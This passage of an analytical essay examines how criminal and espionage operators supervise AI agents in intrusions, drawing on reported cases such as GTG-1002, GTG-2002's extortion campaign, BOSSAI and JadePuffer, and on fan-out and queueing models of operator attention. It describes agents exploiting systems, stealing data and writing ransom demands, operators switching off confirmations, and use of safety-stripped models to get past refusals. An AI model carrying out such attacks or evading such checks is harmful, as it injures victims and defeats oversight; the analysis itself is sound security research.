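In the unattended pipeline, agents saved their findings and any credentials in the operator's workspace. The operator ran the pipeline with exploitation switched on, so an agent that found a weakness could exploit it in the same run.

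Anthropic doesn't describe an approval step between finding a weakness and exploiting it in either workflow, so the two differ less than they first appear to. In the human-directed workflow, the clearest sign of human involvement is the scope file, which limits where the agents may work but not which weaknesses they may exploit there. The operator may also have read each report before allowing the next target, which would have given them a real chance to stop. In the unattended pipeline, one setting authorised the agents in advance to exploit any weakness they found.

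In GTG-1002, by contrast, an operator read a report on a particular weakness before approving its exploitation. GTG-50020's setting gave the same permission before any weakness had been found, which saved the operator some minutes per finding but removed the chance to reject one.

The reason an actor would give up that chance in one workflow and direct the other more closely isn't documented. My guess is that unattended exploitation suits targets the operator doesn't mind losing. If an agent crashes a web application or alerts its owner, a criminal with plenty of other targets has lost little. An actor pursuing one valuable company has more reason to review each finding before using it.

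GTG-50020 also attacked roughly thirty AI companies in about four days. It found one attack path that worked, then repeated it against all of them with small changes. Anthropic doesn't say which workflow carried out these attacks. If a person approved the path the first time, that approval probably covered the other companies too. In GTG-1002's campaign, which had a similar number of targets, an operator reviewed findings before exploitation. GTG-50020's stated goal was access to an unreleased Claude model, and every attempt to get it failed.

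The Chinese-speaking operator who left an agent to choose among software products also combined autonomous and manual exploitation. IT Brew reports that the operator tried to exploit more than 460 targets and that Unit 42 could confirm three successes. The figures don't separate manual from autonomous attempts, so they can't show whether the operator's involvement made an attack more likely to succeed.

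### What an authorised tester has to approve

Approvals keep an authorised tester's agent within what the client has permitted and limit the damage it can do to systems in use. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* recommends that designers prevent an agent from exfiltrating data or carrying out malicious operations unless a human overseer explicitly authorises it. It also recommends keeping a human in the loop whenever an agent works outside a contained test environment.

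The paper treats this as protection against accidents by well-meaning testers, since a criminal can approve an attack on someone who never consented to it.

Suppose a freight company hires a tester, whose agent finds a weakness in the booking server. Before approving exploitation, the tester needs to know that the server is within scope, what might break and who at the company can restart it. The agent may not be able to supply all of this. For example, it can't tell from outside that the server also prints the labels for every parcel leaving the warehouse that afternoon. The client would know this, so the tester has good reason to call them before approving.

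If the agent finds the dispatcher's password, the contract may let it prove that the password works but not read the dispatcher's messages. The tester can decide beforehand that the agent may log in once, record that it succeeded and log out. The agent would still be testing before approval, but within what the client agreed to. For privilege escalation, the tester also needs a record of each account or setting the agent changes, because someone has to restore them afterwards.

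Requiring approval only at the exploitation stage is sometimes too late. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* points out that even a network scan can have catastrophic effects in a power plant, because the equipment is so delicate. There, the tester has to approve the scanning too, or leave it out. Ghanem's proposal to let agents exploit isolated replicas with less supervision also helps here, because the tester can learn what an exploit does before it reaches the real system.

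Some authorised testers put their main check much later. XBOW, a commercial testing agent, reached the top of a leaderboard on HackerOne, a platform through which companies pay for reports of weaknesses in their systems. The company behind XBOW described it as fully autonomous and needing no human input. Mayoral-Vilches (2025) points out in *Cybersecurity AI* that the company's security team nevertheless reviewed the findings before submitting them. HackerOne's policy on automated tools required this review. Automated validators had already checked the findings, in some cases by running the attack to see whether it worked. The human review protected companies from false reports but not from any harm caused by the testing, which had already taken place.

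Mayoral-Vilches argues that a person who can veto the system at any point is a functional part of it, so the system can't be fully autonomous. By this standard GTG-1002 was semi-autonomous, although Anthropic called it the first documented cyberattack "largely executed without human intervention at scale". The two descriptions are compatible, because Anthropic is describing how much of the work was done without people, while Mayoral-Vilches is describing who had the final say. Mayoral-Vilches develops a security agent that competes with XBOW, and so has a commercial interest in how people describe XBOW.

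I think the argument is right about the word "autonomous" but gives too little weight to the stage at which the veto comes. XBOW's reviewers could stop a report from reaching HackerOne, while GTG-1002's operators could stop a break-in. Readers told only that each system had a human veto would learn very little about what it could prevent.

### How many agents have an approval gate

*A Survey on Agentic Security* also scored 35 defensive systems on the same autonomy scale as the 47 offensive ones. The scale measures how much authority a system has, so two systems at different levels may use the same model.

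| Level | What the agent may do | Offensive systems | Defensive systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Recommend actions only | 0 | 5 |
| 1 | Assist a human operator | 3 | 15 |
| 2 | Carry out parts of a workflow, with approval at critical points | 5 | 10 |
| 3 | Plan and act from start to finish, with little or no human intervention | 39 | 5 |

The survey treats every system below Level 3 as having an approval gate. By that definition, 17.0% of the offensive systems have one, compared with 85.7% of the defensive systems. The survey attributes the gap largely to designers' goals. Builders of offensive agents want them to complete a whole attack, while builders of defensive agents worry about explaining the agents' decisions and about the damage a wrong decision could do. For example, disconnecting the wrong server could shut down the organisation the agent is meant to protect.

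These percentages probably overstate how many defensive systems have a gate in the sense used here. A Level 0 system takes no action, so there is nothing for a person to approve. Level 2, where an agent works by itself between a few approvals, is closest to what GTG-1002's operators did. Five of the 47 offensive systems (11%) and 10 of the 35 defensive systems (29%) are at that level. On this narrower count, gates are still more common in defensive systems, but the gap is much smaller.

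GTG-1002 would be hard to classify. Its approvals at critical points suggest Level 2, but a few minutes of human work between hours of agent work could also count as the "minimal" intervention that Level 3 allows. Two researchers could easily disagree about its level, and therefore about whether it had an approval gate at all.

The survey is less useful on authorising wider access. It found 50 papers describing agents that can exploit a weakness, but only 13 that cover privilege escalation, lateral movement and other work after a break-in. Most of the agents in these papers therefore stop at about the point where GTG-1002's operators had to start deciding which stolen credentials Claude could use.

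## Taking data and demanding payment

Once an agent can reach a company's records, Anthropic describes the operators' role as reviewing exfiltration. That review involves at least five separate decisions about what happens to the records, and an operator can make some of these decisions and leave the rest to the agent.

### Five decisions about data

In the freight-company intrusion, the decisions might look like this.

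| Decision | What the agent does | What the operator can still prevent by refusing |
|---|---|---|
| What to search | Opens the customer database and the directors' mailboxes | Anyone reading the records |
| What to copy inside the network | Gathers 60 gigabytes in a folder on one of the company's servers | A bundle that is ready to send |
| What to send out | Copies the folder to the operator's server | The bundle leaving the company |
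| What to keep | Stores the customer records and deletes the parcel-tracking logs | Later use of whatever the operator deletes |
| What to publish or sell | Posts a sample online or offers the records to a buyer | Other people getting the data |

If an operator's approval is needed only to send data out of the network, the agent has already searched, read, sorted and bundled the records by the time the operator decides. Otherwise it couldn't report what there was to steal. If it reports that the directors' emails reveal a dispute with the tax authority, the operator can use the dispute to threaten the directors even after refusing to take any emails. In GTG-1002, the operator also reviewed the results after Claude had downloaded and sorted them.

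An agent can also move data out of the network just by reading it. If the agent runs on a model hosted by an AI company, any text it reads goes to that company's computers. Some of the freight company's records would then leave the network even if the operator refused to exfiltrate anything.

Agents have made it more practical to sort data early. According to SANS, a security training organisation, ransomware gangs once needed "data warehouse managers" to go through stolen data, and AI can now do in hours what took them weeks. If the agent sorts the data before it is taken, the operator can make an informed choice, but the agent has to read everything first. If the data is sorted afterwards, the operator approves the removal of files that nobody has looked at. Some operators avoid the choice by giving a standing instruction, as GTG-20006 did with its scheduled harvesting of cloud storage.

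Publishing stolen records can do more harm than stealing them, because it lets far more strangers find the people in them. GTG-50029, a French-speaking hacktivist whom Anthropic caught in 2026, had agents extract about 140,000 records from a political campaign platform, including people's political opinions. The actor combined stolen material with data from older breaches and published it on the dark web as a service for looking up a political movement's affiliates by name.

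### The extortion campaign of August 2025

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes in detail an agent used for both theft and extortion. A criminal, whom Anthropic labels GTG-2002, used Claude Code to break into networks and steal sensitive records, then threatened to publish them. The campaign may have affected at least 17 organisations in one month, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions.

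The operator kept a file of standing instructions that Claude could consult throughout the work, including preferred methods and a way of prioritising targets. Anthropic says the file was a guide to the operator's preferences and that Claude still made both tactical and strategic decisions. In a sample summary, the operator has turned off confirmations and wants Claude to act without hesitation, then go on to the next victim. Anthropic labels its samples as simulated, so their details are weaker evidence than its findings.

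Anthropic writes that Claude determined which data to exfiltrate. The operator set very wide limits on that choice. In the simulated summaries, the operator asks for broad categories, such as confidential records and citizen records. The stolen data included bank details, patient information and export-controlled defence documents.

Claude also used the victims' financial records to work out how much to demand. Anthropic gives a range of $75,000 to $500,000 in Bitcoin, but writes elsewhere in its report that some demands exceeded $500,000.

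It is less clear who made the final decision on how much to demand. Claude drew up "profit plans" for making money from each victim. The simulated plan has four options: extort the organisation, sell its data, extort individuals such as major donors, or combine these. It includes an estimated chance of success and ends with a recommendation. A plan with options makes most sense if somebody will read it and choose, so the operator probably kept that choice. However, Anthropic gives no example of the operator rejecting or changing a recommendation.

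Even an operator who did choose would have depended heavily on Claude's estimates. Suppose the plan for the freight company offers a $200,000 demand with a 30% chance of payment, or a certain sale of the data for $20,000. The demand is worth $60,000 on average, so the operator picks it. But the operator has no way to check the 30% estimate, and if the true chance is 8%, the demand is worth only $16,000 and the sale was the better option.

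Claude wrote the demands as well. They contained exact financial figures, employee counts and threats based on the regulations in each victim's industry. Victims had 48 to 72 hours to pay, with penalties that grew over time.

Anthropic doesn't make clear who put the ransom notes on victims' machines. One passage says Claude generated the notes, and another says the actor created them. Each note gave a contact email address for that victim, but Anthropic doesn't say who answered the emails, whether anyone negotiated or whether any victim paid. Anthropic's Jacob Klein said that Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end", according to OODA Loop's *Vibe hacking is now a top AI threat*. His description fits the work up to the ransom note, but there is no public evidence about what happened after it.

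### Approving a theft without understanding it

The suspected ShinyHunters affiliates, whom Anthropic groups as GTG-50014, often knew little about the systems they were stealing from. Anthropic found several clusters that used different tools but the same general approach. They broke into a company, went straight to its databases and looked for customer data. If the company supplied online software, they often moved on to its customers and threatened the supplier with a leak of everyone's records.

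This is how one affiliate reached the roughly 200 customer organisations of a single supplier. In a separate supplier breach, an attacker used Claude to help build bulk-export tools and took data from thousands of customer organisations. Operators also stole more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records, and put it on a public website to pressure the provider to pay.

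Suppose an agent in a supplier's network reports that it can export the records of 200 customers and requests approval. The operator recognises perhaps ten of the names and approves the export. One of the customers the operator doesn't recognise is a holding company that runs a women's refuge, and its records include the residents' addresses.

The operator is to blame for the theft, but the request for approval couldn't have protected the refuge, because the operator didn't know the refuge was there. An operator in this position is likely to know the facts that affect their own success, and might have refused if the export had been too slow or the supplier had noticed the intrusion.

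People approve work they can't judge, often with good reason. A hospital director can approve a new scanner without knowing how it works because specialists who know the hospital have examined it and are accountable for mistakes. The operator, however, has only the agent's report to rely on. If the agent exports the wrong 200 accounts, they will still look like customer records, and the operator may never notice the mistake.

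The same ignorance could cause physical damage. GTG-50014's operators claimed that they could remotely control the current of car chargers in the homes of an energy company's customers, which Anthropic doesn't confirm. An operator who relied on an agent for such a claim might not know whether it was true, let alone what changing the current would do to a charger.

### Why people keep the money decisions

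Anthropic says people are still heavily involved in deciding how to make money from what the agents find. Some of that involvement is opportunistic. One GTG-50014 attacker claimed to have collected rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting security weaknesses to two of the companies they had broken into and extorted.

To set a ransom demand, the criminal must judge what the victim can afford, what its insurer will cover and how badly it needs the data back. Help Net Security's *Ransomware negotiation tactics have turned into a business process* (2026), which presents the analysis of Dave Ross of the security company Intel 471, includes victim profiling among the standard tactics. Holt's *A ransomware negotiator who colluded with attackers to scam victims was sentenced* (2026) reports that the negotiator, Angelo Martino, helped take more than $75 million from victims. A reader commenting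 on Schneier on Security's *A ransomware negotiator was working for a ransomware gang* (2026) wrote that Martino had used inside knowledge of victims' insurance limits to raise the payouts. If so, attackers valued this information enough to get it through an accomplice.

Victims also try to influence the criminal's judgement. IT Brew's *Ransomware actors pitch automated chatbots* (2025) reports that negotiators at the security firm GuidePoint appeal to attackers' emotions, for example by telling them that the victim is just a small company founded by two brothers. Someone on the criminal's side has to decide whether to believe this, and a wrong guess can cost the criminal much or all of the payment.

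A bad demand is also harder to correct than a failed login, which an agent can retry within seconds. If the first demand is $50,000, the victim has little reason to accept $500,000 the next day. If the first demand is far too high, the victim may stop replying and call the police.

Payment also exposes the criminal to arrest, because somebody has to control the account that receives the money and turn it into something they can spend. Martino was sentenced to 70 months in prison, although this is only indirect evidence about the people who send demands. The risk of arrest also gives criminals a reason to delegate, since an agent can write to victims without revealing the criminal's native language or habits. A cautious criminal might keep control of the account and have an agent handle the messages.

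### Agents that set ransoms and negotiate

Some gangs already use AI chatbots to communicate with victims. Global Group, a ransomware brand that appeared in June 2025, sent victims to a chatbot that could raise demands and make threats, according to Picus Security research reported in Axios' *Ransomware gangs experiment with AI* (2025). Picus found very few new features in the operation as a whole, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Group Uses AI Chatbot to Intensify Pressure on Victims*. In August 2025, GuidePoint's negotiator told IT Brew that he had not yet encountered such a chatbot.

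Negotiation chatbots seem to have become more common. In *Cybercriminals turn to AI to negotiate ransomware payments*, Urosevic reports that Paul Caiazzo of the security company Quorum Cyber said his team often deals with a chatbot at first, a development of the previous year. Caiazzo was describing the start of talks, so a person may take over later. Fortra's *Hackers are using AI bots to scale ransomware negotiations* (2026) describes a similar division, in which attackers use AI to negotiate at volume while people concentrate on complex or high-value victims.

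Negotiation may also need less judgement than it seems to. Cerutti, Giacomin and Loreggia (2026) found that the language of ransom negotiations follows recognisable routines. A model can learn these routines, but it may not be able to tell whether the other party is lying.

Gangs are also automating how they set the ransom. Самусенко (2026), in *ИИ-вымогатели* ("AI extortionists"), reports that a gang called TITAN says it has a system that sorts stolen documents by confidentiality, looks for the most embarrassing files and signs of tax evasion, and calculates the most the victim can pay. TITAN claims the system can process up to 700 gigabytes in under an hour. The gang benefits if victims believe it knows exactly what they can afford. But members of another gang, The Gentlemen, discussed a similar use of AI in chats that later leaked, where they had less reason to impress victims.

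*Using AI agent* (Israel National News, 2026) describes a November 2026 case in which Russian hackers stole hundreds of thousands of files from an Israeli company and seem to have used an AI agent both to set the ransom and to negotiate its payment. They tried to extort $500,000, so criminals are not delegating only small cases. This is good evidence that people don't always keep the money decisions for themselves, but it doesn't establish that the agent worked unaided, since a person could have approved the sum or followed the negotiation.

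The JadePuffer operation, which the security company Sysdig investigated, comes closer to a ransom demand made without human help. In *JADEPUFFER*, Clark (2026) describes how an agent attacked a company's database server, encrypted 1,342 configuration records, deleted the originals and left a ransom note with a Bitcoin address and an email address. Clark concludes that an AI model drove the extortion from end to end.

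Paying the ransom could not have brought the records back, because the agent displayed the encryption key once but never saved it or sent it anywhere. The Bitcoin address in the demand is a standard example in programmers' documentation, but it also belongs to a working account. Clark can't tell whether the agent reproduced the address from its training data or the operator supplied it. If the agent reproduced it, any payment would have gone to a stranger. The agent's code also contained a claim that it had already copied the data elsewhere, but Clark found no evidence of this.

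An operator who approved this note before the agent left it would have seen a plausible demand and address. The operator would have had to read and understand the agent's code to discover that there was no key to sell.

Clark told CyberScoop (*Sysdig clocks first documented case of agentic ransomware*) that a person had still chosen the victim, set up the servers behind the operation and pointed the agent at its task. *JADEPUFFER evolves* (Clark, 2026) describes how JadePuffer then returned in July with a different approach to payment. The new ransomware protected its keys in a way that let the operator recover them. Its note had no Bitcoin address, so victims had to write to the same email address as before for payment instructions. The security company ZeroFox attributes the improved key handling to deliberate learning by the operator. The new note may mean that the operator had also taken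 back control of where the money went, but it isn't known whether a person or an agent answered the emails.

Agents have set ransom amounts, written demands and negotiated, so it is no longer safe to assume that a person did any of these. There is stronger evidence that people keep control of the account that receives the payment, but mostly because nobody has documented an agent collecting a ransom and handling the money by itself.

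### Autonomy and severity

In its 2026 report, Anthropic warns against treating the most autonomous intrusions as the most dangerous, calling autonomy and harm "separate axes". Autonomy makes an operation larger, faster and cheaper, but many other factors determine how severe the harm is. Consistent with this distinction, a person directed every step of some serious compromises, although Anthropic doesn't identify them.

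GTG-10007, an espionage operation, ran thirteen collection agents on a schedule with no person in the loop, and much of what they gathered was already public, such as military contract postings. In GTG-20006, another espionage operation, a person made each targeting decision. The actor took more than 300,000 national identity records from one North African government authority and registry data on more than half a million companies.

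A ransomware attack on British schools also seems to have had a person closely involved. Baciu found in *3AM Hits European Schools* that the attacker retried failed commands after 40 to 101 seconds, regardless of how much had changed between attempts, but took minutes to begin a new task. Baciu interprets this to mean that a person chose each task and a model handled the retries. The attacker still used the first school's network to reach other schools.

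JadePuffer's first attack encrypted configuration records, while the ransomware in its second was built to encrypt trained AI models. Clark estimates that rebuilding one such model could cost its owner $75,000 to $500,000. The second attack was more dangerous both because the agent was better at getting the ransomware onto the machine and because the ransomware targeted something much more expensive to replace.

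Lower costs can still increase total harm, because they make small victims profitable. Suppose one small charity in twenty would pay a ransom of $5,000. Each attempt is then worth $250 on average, which wouldn't repay two days of a criminal's work but would easily cover a $20 agent run. A criminal who once ignored such charities could now extort hundreds of them, even if each attack was too small to make the news.

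## How many intrusions one operator can supervise

A criminal who attacks hundreds of charities at once can give little thought to each. Robotics researchers studied a similar problem and called the number of machines one person could direct *fan-out*. For intrusions, fan-out is the number of agents or operations one operator can supervise at once.

### Neglect time and interaction time

Olsen and Goodrich calculated fan-out from two quantities in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (2003). *Neglect time* is how long a robot keeps working acceptably after its user stops paying attention to it. *Interaction time* is how long the user needs to work with the robot each time they return to it.

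Suppose a robot drives for nine minutes before it meets an obstacle, and its user takes one minute to redirect it. The robot needs the user for one minute in every ten, so one user can keep ten such robots moving. The general formula is:

fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) ÷ interaction time = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

The "plus one" is the robot that the user is dealing with while the others drive on by themselves.

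A user can therefore supervise more robots if each one works alone for longer or needs less time whenever the user returns to it. But improving one can worsen the other. Olsen and Goodrich imagine a robot that takes instructions in formal logic. It might work alone for a long time, but writing the instructions could take so much effort that the user would gain nothing. An operator who wrote a detailed scope file for every victim might have the same problem.

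Olsen and Goodrich prefer to measure interaction by effort rather than time, because most of it is thinking, which can't be timed reliably. They also expect the effort per robot to rise as a user takes on more robots, since the user has to remember what each one is doing. An operator who returns to the freight company after reading reports on twenty-five other victims has to recall whose password the agent found and why it mattered. The formula therefore probably overestimates how many intrusions one operator can supervise when the number is large.

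### An example with GTG-1002's timings

Anthropic's timings for exploitation in GTG-1002 have midpoints of 150 minutes for Claude's work and 6 minutes for an operator's review, which gives a fan-out of 150 ÷ 6 + 1 = 26.

Each operation would take 6 minutes of the operator's time out of every 156. Thirty operations, roughly the number of organisations that GTG-1002 attacked, would need about 115% of one person's time. To keep up, the operator would have to cut each review to about 5.2 minutes, or to about one minute if the agents finished the same work in 30 minutes.

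| Agent works alone | Operator reviews | Fan-out | Share of one person's time needed for thirty operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 240 minutes | 2 minutes | 121 | 25% |
| 150 minutes | 6 minutes | 26 | 115% |
| 60 minutes | 10 minutes | 7 | 429% |
| 30 minutes | 6 minutes | 6 | 500% |
| 30 minutes | 1 minute | 31 | 97% |

These inputs are illustrative. A midpoint isn't an average, and the extremes of Anthropic's ranges give fan-outs of 7 and 121. It is also unknown how many people ran GTG-1002 or how many attacks they ran at once. Three operators each running ten attacks at once would have been busy only about 38% of the time, so they wouldn't have needed to hurry.

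The formula also assumes that the operator is always available. An operator who works eight hours a day can complete 80 six-minute reviews. An agent that runs day and night on the midpoint timings needs about nine reviews a day, so this operator could keep up with fewer than nine agents.

The calculation can also be done in reverse. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, measured how long robots stayed active and how many a person could operate, then used the equation to work out the interaction effort. An investigator could do the same with an intrusion. If one person kept thirty operations moving, with 150 minutes between reviews of each, the reviews could have averaged at most 5.2 minutes. This is an upper limit on the operator's attention, since the operator may have spent most of those minutes looking at something else.

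### Time spent waiting

The basic formula leaves out some of the time a machine spends waiting for its supervisor. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAV's* (Corbin, Kunzi and Yue, 2009), a set of MIT course slides, lists three kinds of waiting for drones. A drone waits while its operator understands a problem and deals with it, which the formula already counts as interaction time. It may also wait in a queue while the operator attends to other drones, or wait while the operator takes time to respond to a new situation, perhaps because they haven't noticed it.

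The slides summarise Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, who proposed correcting fan-out for these delays. The correction adds the second and third waits to the interaction time:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + queueing time + time to respond) + 1

Suppose each agent's report waits 5 minutes in the queue and another 4 before the operator notices that its turn has come. These waits increase the 6 minutes in the earlier example to 15 and reduce the fan-out from 26 to 11.

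In a simulation of identical drones working independently, Cummings and Mitchell found that accounting for the time drones spend waiting for the operator cut predicted capacity by up to 67%. Most of the delay came from operators losing track of the situation. Even under management by exception, where a drone acts unless the operator objects, capacity fell by 36%. The same cuts would reduce a fan-out of 26 to about 9 or 17, although nobody has shown that the percentages hold for intrusions.

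The 36% is the more relevant figure for an operator on the loop. Removing approval gates eliminates most of the queue, but the operator still has to understand what each agent is doing to be able to object. Switching from approving thirty operations to watching thirty therefore saves less attention than it seems to, unless the operator also watches less closely.

### Why queues build before an operator is fully busy

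An operator with spare time can still keep agents waiting, because spare time can't be saved for later. If two agents finish together, one waits six minutes while the operator reads the other's output, even if the operator has just spent an hour with nothing to read.

Queueing theory gives a simple formula for the average wait when requests arrive at random and reviews vary in length:

average wait = average review time × load ÷ (1 − load)

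Here, load is the share of time the operator is busy. With six-minute reviews, the average wait is 6 minutes at 50% load, 24 minutes at 80% and 54 minutes at 90%. The wait grows steeply because the formula divides by the operator's share of free time, which shrinks towards zero as load rises.

This version exaggerates the problem for a fixed group of agents, because an agent that is already waiting for approval doesn't send another request. The table below accounts for that, and keeps the averages of 150 minutes' work and 6 minutes' review but lets both vary randomly.

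| Operations | Operator busy | Average wait before review starts |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 38% | 3 minutes |
| 20 | 72% | 11 minutes |
| 26 | 88% | 22 minutes |
| 30 | 95% | 34 minutes |
| 40 | Almost 100% | 84 minutes |

Going from ten operations to twenty adds about eight minutes to the average wait, while going from thirty to forty adds about fifty. At 26 operations, the number the basic formula gives, the operator is free 12% of the time, but a typical report waits much longer than it takes to read.

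Real queues could be worse because a lead agent that starts ten sub-agents at once may produce ten reports at about the same time, and requests accumulate overnight while the operator sleeps.

### Three ways out of overload

An operator with too many operations can let the agents wait, shorten the reviews or drop some of the approvals.

Waiting for review adds fairly little time when the agents work slowly. With thirty operations and six-minute reviews, the operator needs 180 minutes to review them all once. If the requests arrive evenly, each agent works for 150 minutes, waits for 24 and has its work reviewed for 6, so each round takes 15% longer than the 156 minutes it would take with no queue.

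If the agents become five times faster, the operator still needs 180 minutes to review all thirty. Each agent now works for 30 minutes and then waits 144 minutes for its next review. The campaign is no faster than before because the operator's reviews alone limit its speed.

Cutting the reviews to one minute removes nearly all of this delay, and the operator returns to each operation almost six times as often. But in one minute the operator can check only the victim's name, the agent's conclusion and a little of the evidence behind it. For example, an operator could see that an agent proposes to use a dispatcher's password, but would have no time to check whether the dispatcher's computer also controls the warehouse doors.

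The operator could instead keep the six-minute reviews but do fewer of them. To supervise thirty of the fast agents, they would have to let each agent complete nearly six jobs between reviews, which eliminates about five of every six approvals. The remaining approvals might still be careful, but they would come after several decisions that nobody had approved.

An operator can avoid all three by attacking fewer organisations or recruiting help. For a criminal, though, a recruit takes a share of the money and may talk to the police.

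Operators who want speed have good reason to choose shorter reviews or fewer approvals. Waiting can hurt the operator, because the victim may fix the weakness or notice the intrusion before the agent continues. A worse review hurts the operator only if it lets through a mistake that matters to them.

This drift can happen without anyone deciding that supervision is unimportant. A six-minute review that barely delayed slow agents can become the biggest delay in the operation after an upgrade to faster ones, even before repeated approvals have made the operator careless. Authorised testers feel the same pressure when a client has paid for a week's work, but the client can ask for fewer simultaneous tests.

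### Experiments with missiles and drones

Cummings and Guerlain (2007) studied how many autonomous vehicles one operator can supervise in *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles*. They had 42 US Navy personnel supervise 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles. The missiles flew themselves, and the participants redirected them to urgent new targets while handling other tasks. With 16 missiles, performance fell significantly on three measures, and participants understood the situation less well.

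The study suggests that performance is likely to drop markedly once a person is busy about 70% of the time. On the midpoint timings from GTG-1002, an operator would reach that level at about eighteen operations, well short of 26. An operator who appears to have nearly a third of the day free may therefore already be making worse decisions.

Other experiments support the idea that more capable machines free up operators' attention. Olsen and Goodrich describe one in which people did mental arithmetic while driving a robot remotely. Participants completed many more arithmetic problems and drove slightly better with the more autonomous of two control schemes, although there were very few of them.

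Intrusions vary more than identical missiles do, so a closer comparison may be the simulation in Mobility Engineering Tech's *Queuing Model for Supervisory Control of Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles*, in which one person supervises a mixed team of aircraft, surface vessels and underwater vehicles. An operator who switches from an intrusion at a freight company to one at a university has to adjust in a similar way, because the important machines and the possible harms are different.

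### What does not carry over to intrusions

The missile result can't establish a maximum number of intrusions per operator, because supervising sixteen missiles for minutes is a very different workload from supervising sixteen intrusions for days. Intrusions should be easier to supervise in one respect, since an agent can wait overnight at an approval gate until its operator is ready, which a missile in flight can't do.

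An intrusion agent's reports are probably harder to judge than the information a missile operator gets. The missile operator can see where each missile is on a display built for the task, while an intrusion operator often has only the agent's written account, and checking it adds to the interaction time.

A more basic difference is in neglect time, which ends when a robot stops being useful to its user. A robot stuck behind a tree makes no progress until the user helps it. An agent with no approval gate may stay useful to a criminal for days while it damages one company after another. Its neglect time is then very long and its fan-out very high, even though the operator is supervising almost nothing.

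Fan-out therefore measures how much work one person can get out of many machines. It indicates how much control that person has only if each return to an agent includes a decision the person is able to make. A rise in fan-out from 26 to 200 could mean that the agents have become better at summarising their findings, or that the operator has stopped asking for them.

Olsen and Goodrich point out that extra robots are useless if there are only two targets to reach. The internet has far more possible victims than any operator could review, so a large intrusion campaign is much more likely to be limited by the operator's attention, the agents' ability or the cost of running them than by a shortage of targets.

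### BOSSAI

BOSSAI, the system whose operator told its agents not to bother them, is the best-documented case of agents producing more material than their operator could handle. Acronis's investigation, published in November 2026, describes a lone operator who used 12 agents to target hundreds of organisations in eleven countries.

Much of the evidence came from the operator's server. The Hacker News' *Taiwan-Based Hacker Used BOSSAI AI Agents to Steal Taipei Emergency Dispatch Records* (2026) reports that the server held more than 90,000 files, including the agents' conversations and the operator's command history. Investigators rarely see this much of the human side of an operation. The agents collected data or gained access at about ten organisations in Taiwan, Mexico and Thailand. The stolen data included emergency dispatch records covering seven districts of Taipei.

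Nine of the twelve agents were active in the period Acronis examined, according to *Taiwan operator used 12 AI agents in cyber attacks* (Lagonsin, 2026). One of Olsen and Goodrich's methods for measuring fan-out is to give a person too many robots and count how many keep working. The other three agents may have been idle because they were broken or no longer needed, so nine may not be the operator's fan-out.

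The operator had tried to reduce the interaction time by telling the agents not to ask questions. This stopped the agents from interrupting for approval, but most of the queue described earlier remained. The agents couldn't communicate with one another, so the operator had to copy one agent's report and paste it into another to continue an attack.

This copying gave the operator many chances to stop an attack, since a report went no further unless the operator pasted it. It is much less clear whether the operator read the reports, because someone moving long reports between nine agents has a strong incentive to skim them.

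False findings added to the operator's workload. Lagonsin reports that more than half of the high- and critical-severity findings from one of the operator's tools were wrong. If such a tool produced 100 serious findings and the operator spent six minutes checking each, more than five of the ten hours would go to weaknesses that don't exist. In one case, The Hacker News reports, a scanning tool flagged a nonexistent critical flaw at Taiwan's national disaster-response centre.

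Part of this problem came from the models. Commercial models mostly refused to help with attacks, so the operator used less reliable, locally run models with their safety training removed. A better model might have produced fewer false findings and taken less of the operator's time, so BOSSAI doesn't establish a general limit of about a dozen agents.

The operator's attention was also spread more widely than the number of agents suggests. In Thailand, the agents selected 489 potential targets across 45 institutions. Spending six minutes on each would have taken about 49 hours, not counting any work on the other ten countries. The operator probably never considered most of the targets individually.

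It is unclear whether BOSSAI had only one operator. The Hacker News reports that Acronis is highly confident the attacker was a single person in Hualien, a city in eastern Taiwan. But Taiwan's Investigation Bureau suspects three people of setting up the system, according to 張 (2026), in *駭客入侵消防救護系統！賣OHCA資訊協助殯葬業搶大體 桃園消防局：已調整安全機制*, a news report on the sale of stolen ambulance data to funeral companies. Radar Digital's *Taiwan investigates ambulance data theft using AI* (2026) notes that neither Acronis nor the police have shown that all three took part in every attack. None of the three has been convicted.

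Both accounts could be right if one person ran the agents while the others dealt with servers or buyers. If all three shared the supervision equally, each had a third of the load, so "one operator, 12 agents" is the wrong ratio.

The Investigation Bureau says that the alleged buyers, funeral companies, used the data to reach families immediately after a death, before their competitors did. Such data loses value while an agent waits for approval, so the operation also had a reason to hurry.

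### GTG-50029

GTG-50029, the French-speaking hacktivist who published a searchable database of a political movement's affiliates, got into more organisations than BOSSAI's operator did, from a much shorter list of targets. Anthropic found that this one person tracked 42 targets and gained internal access to at least 14. They included political parties, media organisations and think tanks in Europe, and their software suppliers.

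| | BOSSAI | GTG-50029 |
|---|---|---|
| People | One according to Acronis; Taiwanese investigators suspect three | One |
| Targets | Hundreds of organisations | 42 tracked targets |
| Data or access obtained | About 10 | At least 14 |
| Models | For attacks, mostly local models without safety training | Claude, through stolen access keys |
| Handling of findings | Operator moved reports between agents by hand | Sub-agents vetted findings from different models |

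The last row may explain part of the difference. GTG-50029 had sub-agents check findings, while BOSSAI's operator had to check them alone. If the sub-agents remove most of the false findings, the operator has fewer reports to read and can cover more targets. The operator then sees only findings that agents have already judged sound, and never sees the ones they rejected.

The comparison can't isolate this effect because GTG-50029 also used stronger models, chose a narrower set of targets, and found a previously unknown weakness that worked on at least four victims' websites. A "tracked target" may also involve more preparation than an organisation that BOSSAI's agents only scanned.

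The campaign ran for about a month on stolen keys, so the 42 targets need not have been attacked at the same time. One person working eight hours a day for thirty days would have had 240 hours, or nearly six hours per target. Building tools, including the search platform, must have taken some of that time, but the rest could still have allowed some careful decisions about each victim.

Anthropic's description of the campaign suggests less supervision than this. Anthropic lists GTG-50029 among operations whose agents worked against several victims in parallel, for hours or days at a time, with minimal human input. It also reports that, across the cases it investigated, individual operators handled dozens of victims in parallel. Those numbers are good evidence of how many organisations one person can now attack, but estimating how many intrusions one person can supervise would also require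 a record of what the operator read and how often the operator changed what an agent did next.

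## Whether an operator can stop an agent in time

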